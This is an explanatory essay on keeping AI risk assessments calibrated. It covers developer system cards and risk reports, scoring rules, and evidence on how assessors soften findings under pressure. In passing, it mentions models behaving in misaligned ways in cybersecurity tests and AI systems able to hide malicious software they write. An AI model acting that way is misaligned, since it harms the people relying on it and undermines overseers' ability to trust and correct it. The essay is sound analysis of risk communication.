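# Keeping AI risk assessments calibrated when readers want reassurance

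## What does it mean for an AI risk assessment to be calibrated?

An AI risk assessment is a judgment about how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm, and how serious that harm would be. The companies that build the most capable systems write assessments of their own models, and government bodies write others. Chief executives use them to decide whether to release a model, and ministers use them to decide whether to draft a law. An assessment is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a one in five chance happen about one time in five. Calibration is hard to achieve for AI, partly because many of the people who commission, approve and read the assessments want the estimated risk to be low. It is also hard to check, because the worst harms, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, have not happened, so nobody can compare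 the estimates with how often they occur.

### Who writes the assessments, and for whom

A developer publishes a *system card* alongside a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The format descends from the model card, a short technical disclosure that researchers proposed in 2019. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) criticized model cards for lacking a standard way to report risk and for suiting general-purpose systems poorly. System cards are far longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, fills more than 200 pages, and Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests in it. Customers, journalists, outside researchers and regulators read system cards, though they may read only the first few pages.

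A *risk report* is a periodic argument about how large the risks from a developer's models are, given its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, calls for one every three to six months. The company's specialists draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then approve it and decide what the company does with the models. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees a redacted version.

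Civil servants or intelligence analysts write a *government assessment*, and their superiors clear it before it goes to ministers and other officials. Part of it may reach the public, as with the evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute, a state testing body, chooses to publish. The writers do not profit from the model, but they often depend on its developer for access, and their superiors may have a policy to defend. Sherman and Eisenberg, who profiled five AI systems without the vendors' help, wrote that an outsider can include damaging facts that a developer would leave out to protect its reputation, but lacks some of the developer's knowledge of the system.

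### How a test score becomes a verdict

Most readers remember a report's *headline verdict*, the short conclusion near the front. The summary table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives four, none with percentages. The verdict is "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by an AI model and known chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons.

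To get from test results to a phrase like these, the company judges whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability set in advance in its safety policy that triggers further duties. Anthropic's threshold CB-1 concerns a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. For the September system card, the company gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks on which it regards a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. On another test, about evading the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, while even the "low concern" mark required all ten.

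From these mixed results, Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1, and it treated the model as if they did. It applied classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, a bounty for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. Taking these safeguards into account, it rated the risk "low, but still not negligible". Someone had to choose the 0.80, weigh two passes against a failure, decide how cautiously to read an unclear total, and estimate how well the safeguards work. Each of these steps required judgment, and at each one the assessor could have chosen a more reassuring answer.

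*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, not risk. Whether harm follows, and how much, depends on who wants to attack, what they attack and how well the target's defenses hold.

For its higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic made a *rule-out assessment*, an argument that a model has not reached a threshold. A model would reach CB-2 if it could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. No expert who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's, and reviewers found few new ideas and many over-optimistic plans. Some evidence pointed the other way. In one exercise, biologists worked with the model and AI specialists for 16 hours to devise defenses against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish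 the plant-disease specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached the threshold.

Ruling a capability out is harder than ruling it in. One success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may mean only that the testers stopped early or that the model refused the task. Because refusals can hide a capability, Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on a version of the model without the usual ones. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so to rule out that capability the company now relies mainly on the experience of its own staff, who do not find the model close to replacing them.

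In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help. On 3 September, the company reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had met the threshold. The August statement was true, but it would have been equally true if the probability had been 5% or 95%.

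### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Suppose that an assessor makes 100 claims, gives each a 20% chance, and 35 of them come true. The assessor has understated the danger, and the *Brier score* measures the error. To calculate it, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if not) for each claim, square it, and average the squares. A perfect score is zero. Here each of the 35 true claims adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the total and each of the 65 false ones adds 0.2² = 0.04, so the mean is 0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.04 = 0.25. If the assessor had given every claim a 35% chance, the score would have been 0.2275. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point gap between the stated 20% and the observed 35%.

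An assessor who gives each of 100 dangers a 35% probability is perfectly calibrated if 35 of them happen, but doesn't help anyone decide which to prepare for. These forecasts lack *resolution*, the degree to which an assessor's probabilities separate the things that happen from the things that don't. Suppose a colleague gives 80% to forty of the dangers, of which 32 happen, and 5% to the other sixty, of which 3 happen. The colleague is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.0925, compared with 0.2275 for the first assessor (lower is better).

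| Assessor | Stated chance | Calibration error | Resolution | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 20% for all | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Constant hedger | 35% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| Alarmed | 50% for all | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Discriminating | 80% for forty, 5% for sixty | 0 | 0.135 | 0.0925 |

In each row the score is 0.2275, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution.

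AI risk reports could keep using the same hedge even as the risk changes. In a pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic called the risk of harmful autonomous action by its models "very low, but not completely negligible". Its February 2026 verdict on sabotage was nearly the same. In April, in a risk update on a stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". This openly acknowledged the rise, but the verdict was still "very low", so a reader who followed only the verdict would have seen no change until August, when it became "low".

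The alarmed assessor in the table does exactly as badly as the reassuring one. Caution belongs in the decision rather than the estimate, since one can install strong safeguards at a 5% chance of disaster without calling it 50%. People who worry about catastrophe may feel that overstating the risk is safer, and they have a point if a missed disaster is far worse than a false alarm, but they can act on that concern without changing the estimate. Jackson and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, which is compatible with calibration as long as the upper bound is labeled as one. Such labels get lost, though, and in its September card Anthropic for once erred toward alarm by presenting a precaution as a finding. In the body of the card, it wrote that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1 and that full confidence was difficult,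 but in the executive summary it wrote flatly that the model has those capabilities.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

A *likelihood term* is a word or phrase, such as "unlikely", that stands for a range of probabilities. *Analytic confidence* separately describes how good the evidence behind the judgment is. We can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If we know nothing about two boxers, we might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but we would have very little confidence in that estimate. A report that one boxer has a broken hand should change it a lot, but the results of earlier tosses should not change our estimate for a coin we know is fair.

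Judging by the September card, Anthropic separated likelihood from confidence in one part of its August 2026 risk report but not in another. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were no longer informative and it saw early signs of acceleration. For misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and gave its own increased uncertainty as the reason.

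Uncertainty about a low risk estimate can be a sound reason to raise it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of disaster is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, six times the figure the assessor started with. When an estimate is close to zero, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower. Readers still need to know both the estimate and how strong the evidence is, because a risk rated "low" on good evidence may need more safeguards, while one rated "low" for lack of evidence needs better tests. They also need to know what "low" means. Intelligence agencies have published scales that tie such words to percentages. Without a scale, one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in a million.

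### Why catastrophes are hard to score

A probability can be scored only if it is attached to an event that observers can recognize and a date by which it should have happened. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the words and declines to adopt any statutory definition. California's law on frontier AI, by contrast, refers to events with more than 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage, so a forecast that such an event will happen by a given date could be scored.

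One could score the calibration of risk assessments given enough events. Suppose that ten independent reports each give a 5% chance of harm. If that figure is right, the chance that no harm follows any of them is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the true chance is 20%, no harm still follows 11% of the time. Ten reports without harm therefore favor the 5% figure by less than six to one, and a moderately sceptical reader could reasonably remain unconvinced. For smaller probabilities, the record provides almost no evidence. Ten reports pass without harm 99% of the time if the true chance is 0.1%, and 90% of the time if it is 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 reports without harm, or 75 to 150 years at Anthropic's pace. The reports are also not independent, since successive models share training methods, safeguards and blind spots.

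The Brier score doesn't help much either, because it barely penalizes errors between small probabilities. An assessor who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% has understated the risk tenfold, but their expected score is less than 0.0001 worse than if they had said 1%.

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to check it against, yet the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. Two years earlier, Sherman and Eisenberg had concluded that without data on actual harms, a numerical risk score depends on subjective weightings and reproduces the biases of whoever assigns it.

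Assessors can check the parts of a risk assessment. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's assumptions with controlled trials, for instance on how much better novice hackers do with an AI system's help. Anthropic has stated one expectation that can be checked. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test that asks a model to find the causes of real faults Anthropic's engineers have already solved. But an assessment can have well-calibrated parts and still be miscalibrated as a whole. If an attack needs three steps and each has a 10% chance of success, the attack succeeds one time in a thousand if the steps are independent, and up to one time in ten if they tend to succeed or fail together. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious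 software is probably also good at hiding it.

Outsiders can also judge whether an argument supports its conclusion without waiting for a catastrophe. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found inadequate support for the conclusion that the risk was "very low".

### Softening

If outcomes will not reveal that a conclusion is too reassuring, readers have to look for the error in the document and the work behind it. *Softening* is any change of wording, emphasis, scope or method that makes a finding more reassuring than its evidence supports. People can soften a finding without lying or even meaning to. A company that lowers its risk estimate because a new safeguard works is not softening, because the evidence supports the lower estimate.

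The simplest way to understate a risk is to use a weaker word, such as "possible" where the draft had "likely". Dropping a caveat is almost as simple. In February's table, Anthropic attached "substantial uncertainty" to its verdict on novel weapons, but in the sentence beneath the table it wrote that risks were low for each of its priority threats, without mentioning the uncertainty. The omission is small and the table is nearby, but a journalist who quotes the sentence will not reproduce the table.

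An assessment with a narrow scope can understate risk even if every statement in it is accurate. A verdict on the models a company has released, for example, doesn't cover any stronger model that its staff use internally. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they examine a few scenarios and leave the rest of the risk uncounted. If readers take a lower bound for a best estimate, it understates the risk relative to the evidence, whether the mistake is theirs or the assessors'. Test design can also bias the result before anyone writes the report. Testers who give a model too little time, or who record its refusals as inability, will get a low score that they can then report honestly.

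A report with a reassuring summary can also contain worrying findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the gravest item in the August risk report was in Section 4, rather than the new "low" rating or the unreleased model disclosed with it. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not run on the company's human-feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. The company's verdicts may already account for this, but a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell. Summaries can also misstate the risk by accident, in either direction. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier system card, which had rated the alignment risk "low" where the body had "very low".

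Delaying an assessment can leave readers reassured even if its wording doesn't change. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed publicly. The 30 days begin only when the company itself makes that determination, and the model is already in use by then.

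## How does the wish for reassurance change what assessors write?

Several people may soften the same finding in turn. Suppose a specialist finds that a model gives real help to people trying to build a weapon. She drafts "significant help", then changes it to "some help" because she expects an argument, and her manager changes that to "limited help" before it goes to the lawyers. Each could defend the word they chose. Economists and psychologists have studied the parts of this process separately and outside the context of AI, and the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

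### How much a vague word can cover

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who writes to a reader, whose action then affects them both. In the simplest version, applied to risk assessment, the sender is an assessor who knows the true risk, which lies between 0 and 1, and the reader at first considers every level equally likely. The reader wants an estimate as close to the truth as possible, while the assessor wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 below the truth. Each loses the square of the gap between the estimate they want and the reader's final estimate. Neither loss depends directly on what the assessor writes, and the reader can't check it.

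Exact numbers stop being informative when assessors lean toward reassurance. If the reader believed the numbers, an assessor who saw a risk of 0.5 would write 0.4. A reader who knew about this bias would add 0.1 back, so the assessor would write 0.3, and so on until the numbers no longer conveyed the risk.

Vague words can survive. Suppose the assessor uses only "low" and "high", and switches from one to the other at some level *a*. A reader who sees "low" estimates the middle of the range it covers, *a*/2, and a reader who sees "high" estimates (1 + *a*)/2. An assessor whose true risk is exactly *a* would like the reader to believe *a* − 0.1. At the switching point the two words must serve her equally well, so *a* − 0.1 has to lie halfway between the two estimates:

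*a* − 0.1 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = 0.7.

"Low" therefore covers every risk from 0 to 0.7, and the reader takes it to mean 0.35. "High" covers the rest, and the reader takes it to mean 0.85. An assessor who knows that the risk is 0.65 wants the reader to think it is 0.55. The reader's estimate will be 0.20 away from that if she writes "low" and 0.30 away if she writes "high", so she writes "low", just as she would if the risk were 0.05.

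The assessor can't add a third word, "medium". The same condition at each boundary makes every range shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. With three ranges, the middle one would have to be longer than 0.4 and the lowest longer than 0.8, but all three must add up to 1. Halving the bias allows three words, with boundaries at about 0.53 and 0.87. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the assessor's words carry no information.

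A reader who understands this isn't misled on average, because the risks behind the word "low" average 0.35. In the terms of the previous section, the reader stays calibrated but loses resolution. The assessor is also worse off, with an average loss of about 0.041 instead of the 0.01 she would have had if she had always told the truth and the reader had believed her. A developer that could bind itself in advance to exact reporting would gain, even though it would be tempted to shade each report.

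Real readers rarely know how large the bias is, and anyone who takes "low" in its everyday sense will underestimate the risk. The model also leaves out facts that a reader can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. A suspicious reader then treats silence as bad news, since a sender with a good result would have shown it. AI risk reports contain both verifiable results, such as a virology test that someone with access to the AI model could rerun, and judgments such as "very low" that nobody can check this way. Readers can draw conclusions from silence about a test only if they know that the developer ran it.

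### Wanting an answer and finding it

The assessor in this model knows the truth and chooses her words to suit her readers. Many real assessors probably convince themselves first that the risk is low, and vague terms make that easier.

Psychologists had repeatedly found that people judge probabilities about as well in words as in numbers. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, predicted a difference among people who wanted a particular answer, and tested this in an accounting setting, where such motives are common. The verbal judgments were more biased than the numerical ones, yet seemed easier to justify. Piercey's explanation is that someone who writes "somewhat possible" can redefine the phrase if things go badly. The new meaning is close enough to the old one to be believable, so the writer can be optimistic without feeling exposed. An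 assessor who wrote "unlikely" instead of "3%" can say after an accident that the word always allowed for a 30% chance.

This is one experiment on accounting judgments, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a risk report. It also compares two formats, and numbers may still be distorted even if they are distorted less than words. Even so, it is a specific reason to worry about headline verdicts without percentages, such as the four in Anthropic's February report.

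Assessors can be motivated by their employer as well as by their own hopes. Courts hire psychologists and psychiatrists to evaluate defendants, often using standard scoring instruments that should leave little room for personal judgment. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, Murrie and colleagues found that evaluators still tend to skew the scores towards the side that retained them. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* attributes this partly to a feeling of being on a team, and partly to an unconscious tunnel vision that makes evidence for one's own side stand out. Surveyed evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, yet they recommend willpower and introspection as the cure.

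Another possible explanation is that lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. Most of this research uses records of actual cases, and as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out, such field studies can show that experts are partial but not why. Similar selection could happen at an AI company, where people who think AI development is too dangerous are less likely to apply. But a company's safety team may also attract people who worry more than most, so selection doesn't necessarily favor reassurance.

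### Tact

People also soften bad news out of kindness, and listeners know it. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop insomnia in the coming year, and "possibly" deafness. The two conditions were about equally common. For each, participants rated how well every figure from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor really thought. The best-matching figure averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

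The researchers then asked why the doctor had put it that way. Only 17.4% thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, but 60% thought so about deafness. People who took the wording as tact put the chance of deafness at 74%, while those who took it as uncertainty put it at 55%. Among the 295 people who took it as uncertainty for both conditions, the gap between the conditions disappeared (57% for insomnia, 56% for deafness). So the worse condition seemed more likely mainly because more people thought the doctor was breaking the news gently. But the researchers didn't assign participants to either interpretation, so some may have settled on a high figure first and then used tact to explain it.

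A reader who sees "possible" next to "epidemic" also has to guess whether the writer softened the word out of tact. Readers who assume so will raise their estimate of the risk, which partly corrects for the softening if they are right but overestimates the risk if the writer meant the word literally. Two people can therefore read the same sentence and reach estimates almost twenty points apart, and neither can tell from the text who is right.

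Do speakers really shade the truth as much as listeners suspect? Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, gave 132 Americans a 50% risk to pass on to a friend, once about a second-hand car that might break down and once about shares that might lose value. They chose from seven phrases, running from "a very small probability" through "evenly probable" to "quite probable", and afterwards picked the intention that best described what they had been doing. About 42% of the stated intentions were to be tactful or to be cautious in case the speaker turned out to be wrong. Adding the two scenarios together gives the following picture:

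| Speaker's stated aim | Choices | Understated the risk | Chose "evenly probable" | Overstated the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To give the probability | 136 | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| To be tactful | 69 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious in case of error | 41 | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Speakers who wanted to be tactful or to protect themselves understated the risk about four times as often as those who only wanted to give the probability. The two groups overstated it about equally often. Across all speakers, though, overstatement was more common than understatement, so the experiment shows that tact and self-protection add understatements, but not that people soften bad news on balance. In the car scenario, ten of the speakers who were protecting themselves against error understated the risk and ten overstated it, presumably because a friend can blame you for either a missed warning or a false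 alarm.

The participants stated their intentions after choosing a phrase, so some may have been rationalizing. A chat with a friend about a car also differs greatly from a report to a chief executive, where an employee with a career at stake has more to protect than an online participant paid 15 cents.

### Orders, edits and silence

Internal auditors provide better evidence about the workplace. They check their own employer's controls and report what is wrong, so their position resembles that of a developer's risk team. Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor of business, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, surveyed heads of internal audit departments in North America, 494 of them according to a 2015 account in the Journal of Accountancy. Nearly 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said that someone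 had directed them not to do audit work in high-risk areas, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. The second instruction is harder to detect from outside because it leaves no altered finding.

A much larger survey, of more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries, produced a lower figure. In it, 23% said they had been directed to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed to be valid, according to CFO, a publication for finance executives. Another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who wrote the report, added the two groups to get a "pressure score" of 34%. This is reasonable as an upper estimate, though people may decline to answer for other reasons. The North American survey's figure may be higher partly because it covered only heads of department, who deal directly with top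 executives.

Pressure to suppress findings can come from within an auditor's own department as well as from the top. *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?*, a summary of the audit profession's research by the recruitment firm Barclay Simpson, reported that heads of audit most often named the chief executive as the source (38%), while ordinary auditors most often named their own department (44%). Colleagues can therefore soften a finding before anyone outside the team has read it. Auditors who resisted described losing their jobs, hearing less from senior management, and being gossiped about.

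The surveys count people who received such an instruction, but they don't show how many complied or how often it happened. They also miss self-censorship. An auditor who leaves out a finding because she can guess what her manager would say can truthfully answer that she received no such instruction. Some writers similarly leave out uncertainty because they expect readers to trust them less if they admit it.

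Edits that look harmless one by one can add up. Suppose a draft puts the chance of some harm at 20%, and four reviewers in turn each lower the figure by 15% of its current value. The first reviewer changes it to 17%, which is well within the range of honest disagreement, but after the fourth it is about 10%. The changes would have tended to cancel out if some reviewers had revised the risk upwards.

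A company's lawyers have a reason to remove a frank sentence about a known danger, because a plaintiff could quote it in court. They also have a reason to insist on warnings, since a company that warned its customers is usually easier to defend than one that reassured them. Legal review may leave a report with more general warnings and fewer of the specific admissions that would help a reader estimate the risk.

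It is unclear how far the auditors' experience applies to AI companies. Many internal auditors report pressure from managers even though they can cite professional standards in response. A risk team writing about a new kind of danger has fewer settled rules to cite. On the other hand, at least 200 Anthropic employees see the full risk report, so an outright order to delete a finding would be hard to hide from all of them. They could much more easily miss small edits, or findings that assessors softened because they anticipated what readers wanted.

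### When alarm pays

AI developers may also benefit from making their models sound dangerous. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced American models were dangerously powerful, and called for regulation and for independent tests before release. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and midterm elections were approaching. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke that the companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set their own safety rules while no regulator did. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

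Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's reply is stronger because, unlike speeches, a pause in training sets a company back against its competitors, so a company that did not believe its own warnings would be less likely to accept one. A company might call for regulation for years because it is sincere, or because it expects to do well under rules it helped to write. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false. Raising alarm was also a political disadvantage in Washington, where President Trump was dismissing talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

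Readers have more trouble correcting for an assessor's bias when they don't know its direction. In Sobel and Crawford's model, they do know it. If the assessor wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 too low, "low" means 0.35. If the assessor wants it to be 0.1 too high, "low" covers only the risks from 0 to 0.3 and means 0.15. A reader who doesn't know which way the assessor leans can't tell which of these to believe.

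The direction of the distortion may also differ between claims in the same document. A developer can profit when people believe that its model is extraordinarily capable, and also when they believe that its safeguards have the danger under control, so one would expect it to exaggerate the capability and play down the danger. Outsiders have had a good opportunity to check one claim about capability. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, quoted a skeptic who suspected hype because the company was describing a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate.

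*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the model was a step up over earlier ones, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer video had drawn accusations of alarmism, put himself at "50/50" on the question. Commentators rarely put a number on the chance that they have misled their audience.

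The fullest check was *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separated two abilities that Anthropic had announced together. One is exploiting a known software flaw, which means turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Skeptics who had seen no difference between the two models were relying on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

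The evidence was weaker for the other ability, finding flaws. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a large search with older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

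So Anthropic's claim was well founded for one ability and unproven for the other, which is a milder fault than the skeptics alleged. However, Epoch AI's evidence was not fully independent of AI developers. Several of the scores in its index came from developers' own publications, and much of the praise for the model's ability to find flaws came from companies that had received the model through Anthropic's program.

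## Do readers lose trust when assessors admit uncertainty or bad news?

People who soften an assessment often say that the public would panic if told plainly about the danger, or that readers would stop trusting an assessor who admitted uncertainty. If they were right, some softening might be justified, because a frank report doesn't protect anyone if nobody believes it.

This argument does not distinguish between trust in the source, belief in the finding, and willingness to act as the source wishes, although one can rise while another falls. A patient may trust a doctor more for mentioning a drug's side effects and then decline the drug.

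### Admitting uncertainty

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version gave only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third included a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

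Readers who saw only the estimate rated the number's trustworthiness at 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who also saw the range rated it 4.31, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Those who read the vague sentence rated it 3.51. Readers trusted the report's writers about as much with the range (4.58) as without it (4.55), and slightly less with the vague sentence (4.19).

Pooling the four online experiments gives the following changes, in standard deviations, compared with readers who saw no mention of uncertainty:

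| What the text added | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range beside the estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying the figure could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.15 means that 56% of the comparison group trusted the number more than the average reader of the range did (with no effect, it would be 50%). For the vague sentence, the share is 71%.

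Words may have done worse than numerical ranges because they gave readers less information. The range for unemployment put the error at about 5% either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything. But readers paid surprisingly little attention to how wide a range was. In another experiment, the text reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" barely changed how much people trusted the figure. Readers ought to trust a number less if it could be off by 85%, so admitting uncertainty did little damage to trust here partly because readers made little use of the range.

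The format of the range affected trust more than its width did. Writing the same range as "±99,000" lowered trust in the unemployment figure, although the ± format had no significant effect in a later experiment on migration. The word "estimated" on its own didn't lower trust, but it also didn't make readers think the number was less certain, so an assessor who relies on it hasn't really conveyed any uncertainty.

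The migration experiment had 1,050 participants, chosen to match the British population. Those who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less, but they reacted to the admission of uncertainty the same way as everyone else. On the BBC website, some visitors to a live article read that unemployment was 3.9%, while others read that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those shown the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the others did. The respondents were mostly men with degrees, so their results probably apply less well to the general public than those of the migration experiment.

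A larger follow-up used COVID-19 statistics, which readers had more reason to care about. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people and again found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in the source.

Earlier studies of environmental health risks were less encouraging. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes one study in which giving a range made the government seem honest to most people. In a similar study, opinion split evenly, and about a third thought the range made the government look less competent. A later reanalysis found that 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of the opposite. Admitting uncertainty can therefore raise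 some readers' trust and lower others', even when the average effect is near zero.

All these figures describe the present or recent past, whereas an AI risk report mostly concerns things that have not happened. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. Still, Anthropic's February assessment of novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", closely resembles the kind of sentence that reduced trust the most. A best estimate with a range would probably reduce trust less, if the company were willing to commit to one.

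### Admitting bad news

An assessor can be quite certain of bad news. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, different descriptions of a vaccine. Some descriptions openly disclosed good features, some openly disclosed bad ones, and others were vague and reassuring. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

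Disclosing bad news openly made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people any more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Officials who worry that candor can do harm are therefore right, but they can't avoid harm by being vague.

Candor doesn't always reduce acceptance. In a similar experiment with 2,097 people in Britain, detailed information about the vaccines, including trial results, had no significant effect on whether participants intended to get vaccinated. Whether candor reduces acceptance presumably depends on how bad the news is compared with what people already expected.

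A frank report may lose an AI developer some customers or a government's permission for a release, much as frankness about a vaccine may lower uptake, even if readers think better of the developer for publishing it. A health authority can say that lower uptake harms the public, because vaccination saves lives. But a developer can't assume that losing customers does harm, because if its model is dangerous, some people ought to stay away from it.

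Reassurance can also reduce trust later, if events contradict it. In one experiment on vaccine announcements, a government representative either spoke with certainty or acknowledged uncertainty, and participants then saw conflicting information. Trust and intention to get vaccinated both fell further among those who had heard the confident version, each by about a third of a standard deviation. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 vaccine-hesitant people. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and most of that group complained that important information was missing. The survey is weaker evidence, because people who already distrust an authority may blame its communication afterwards.

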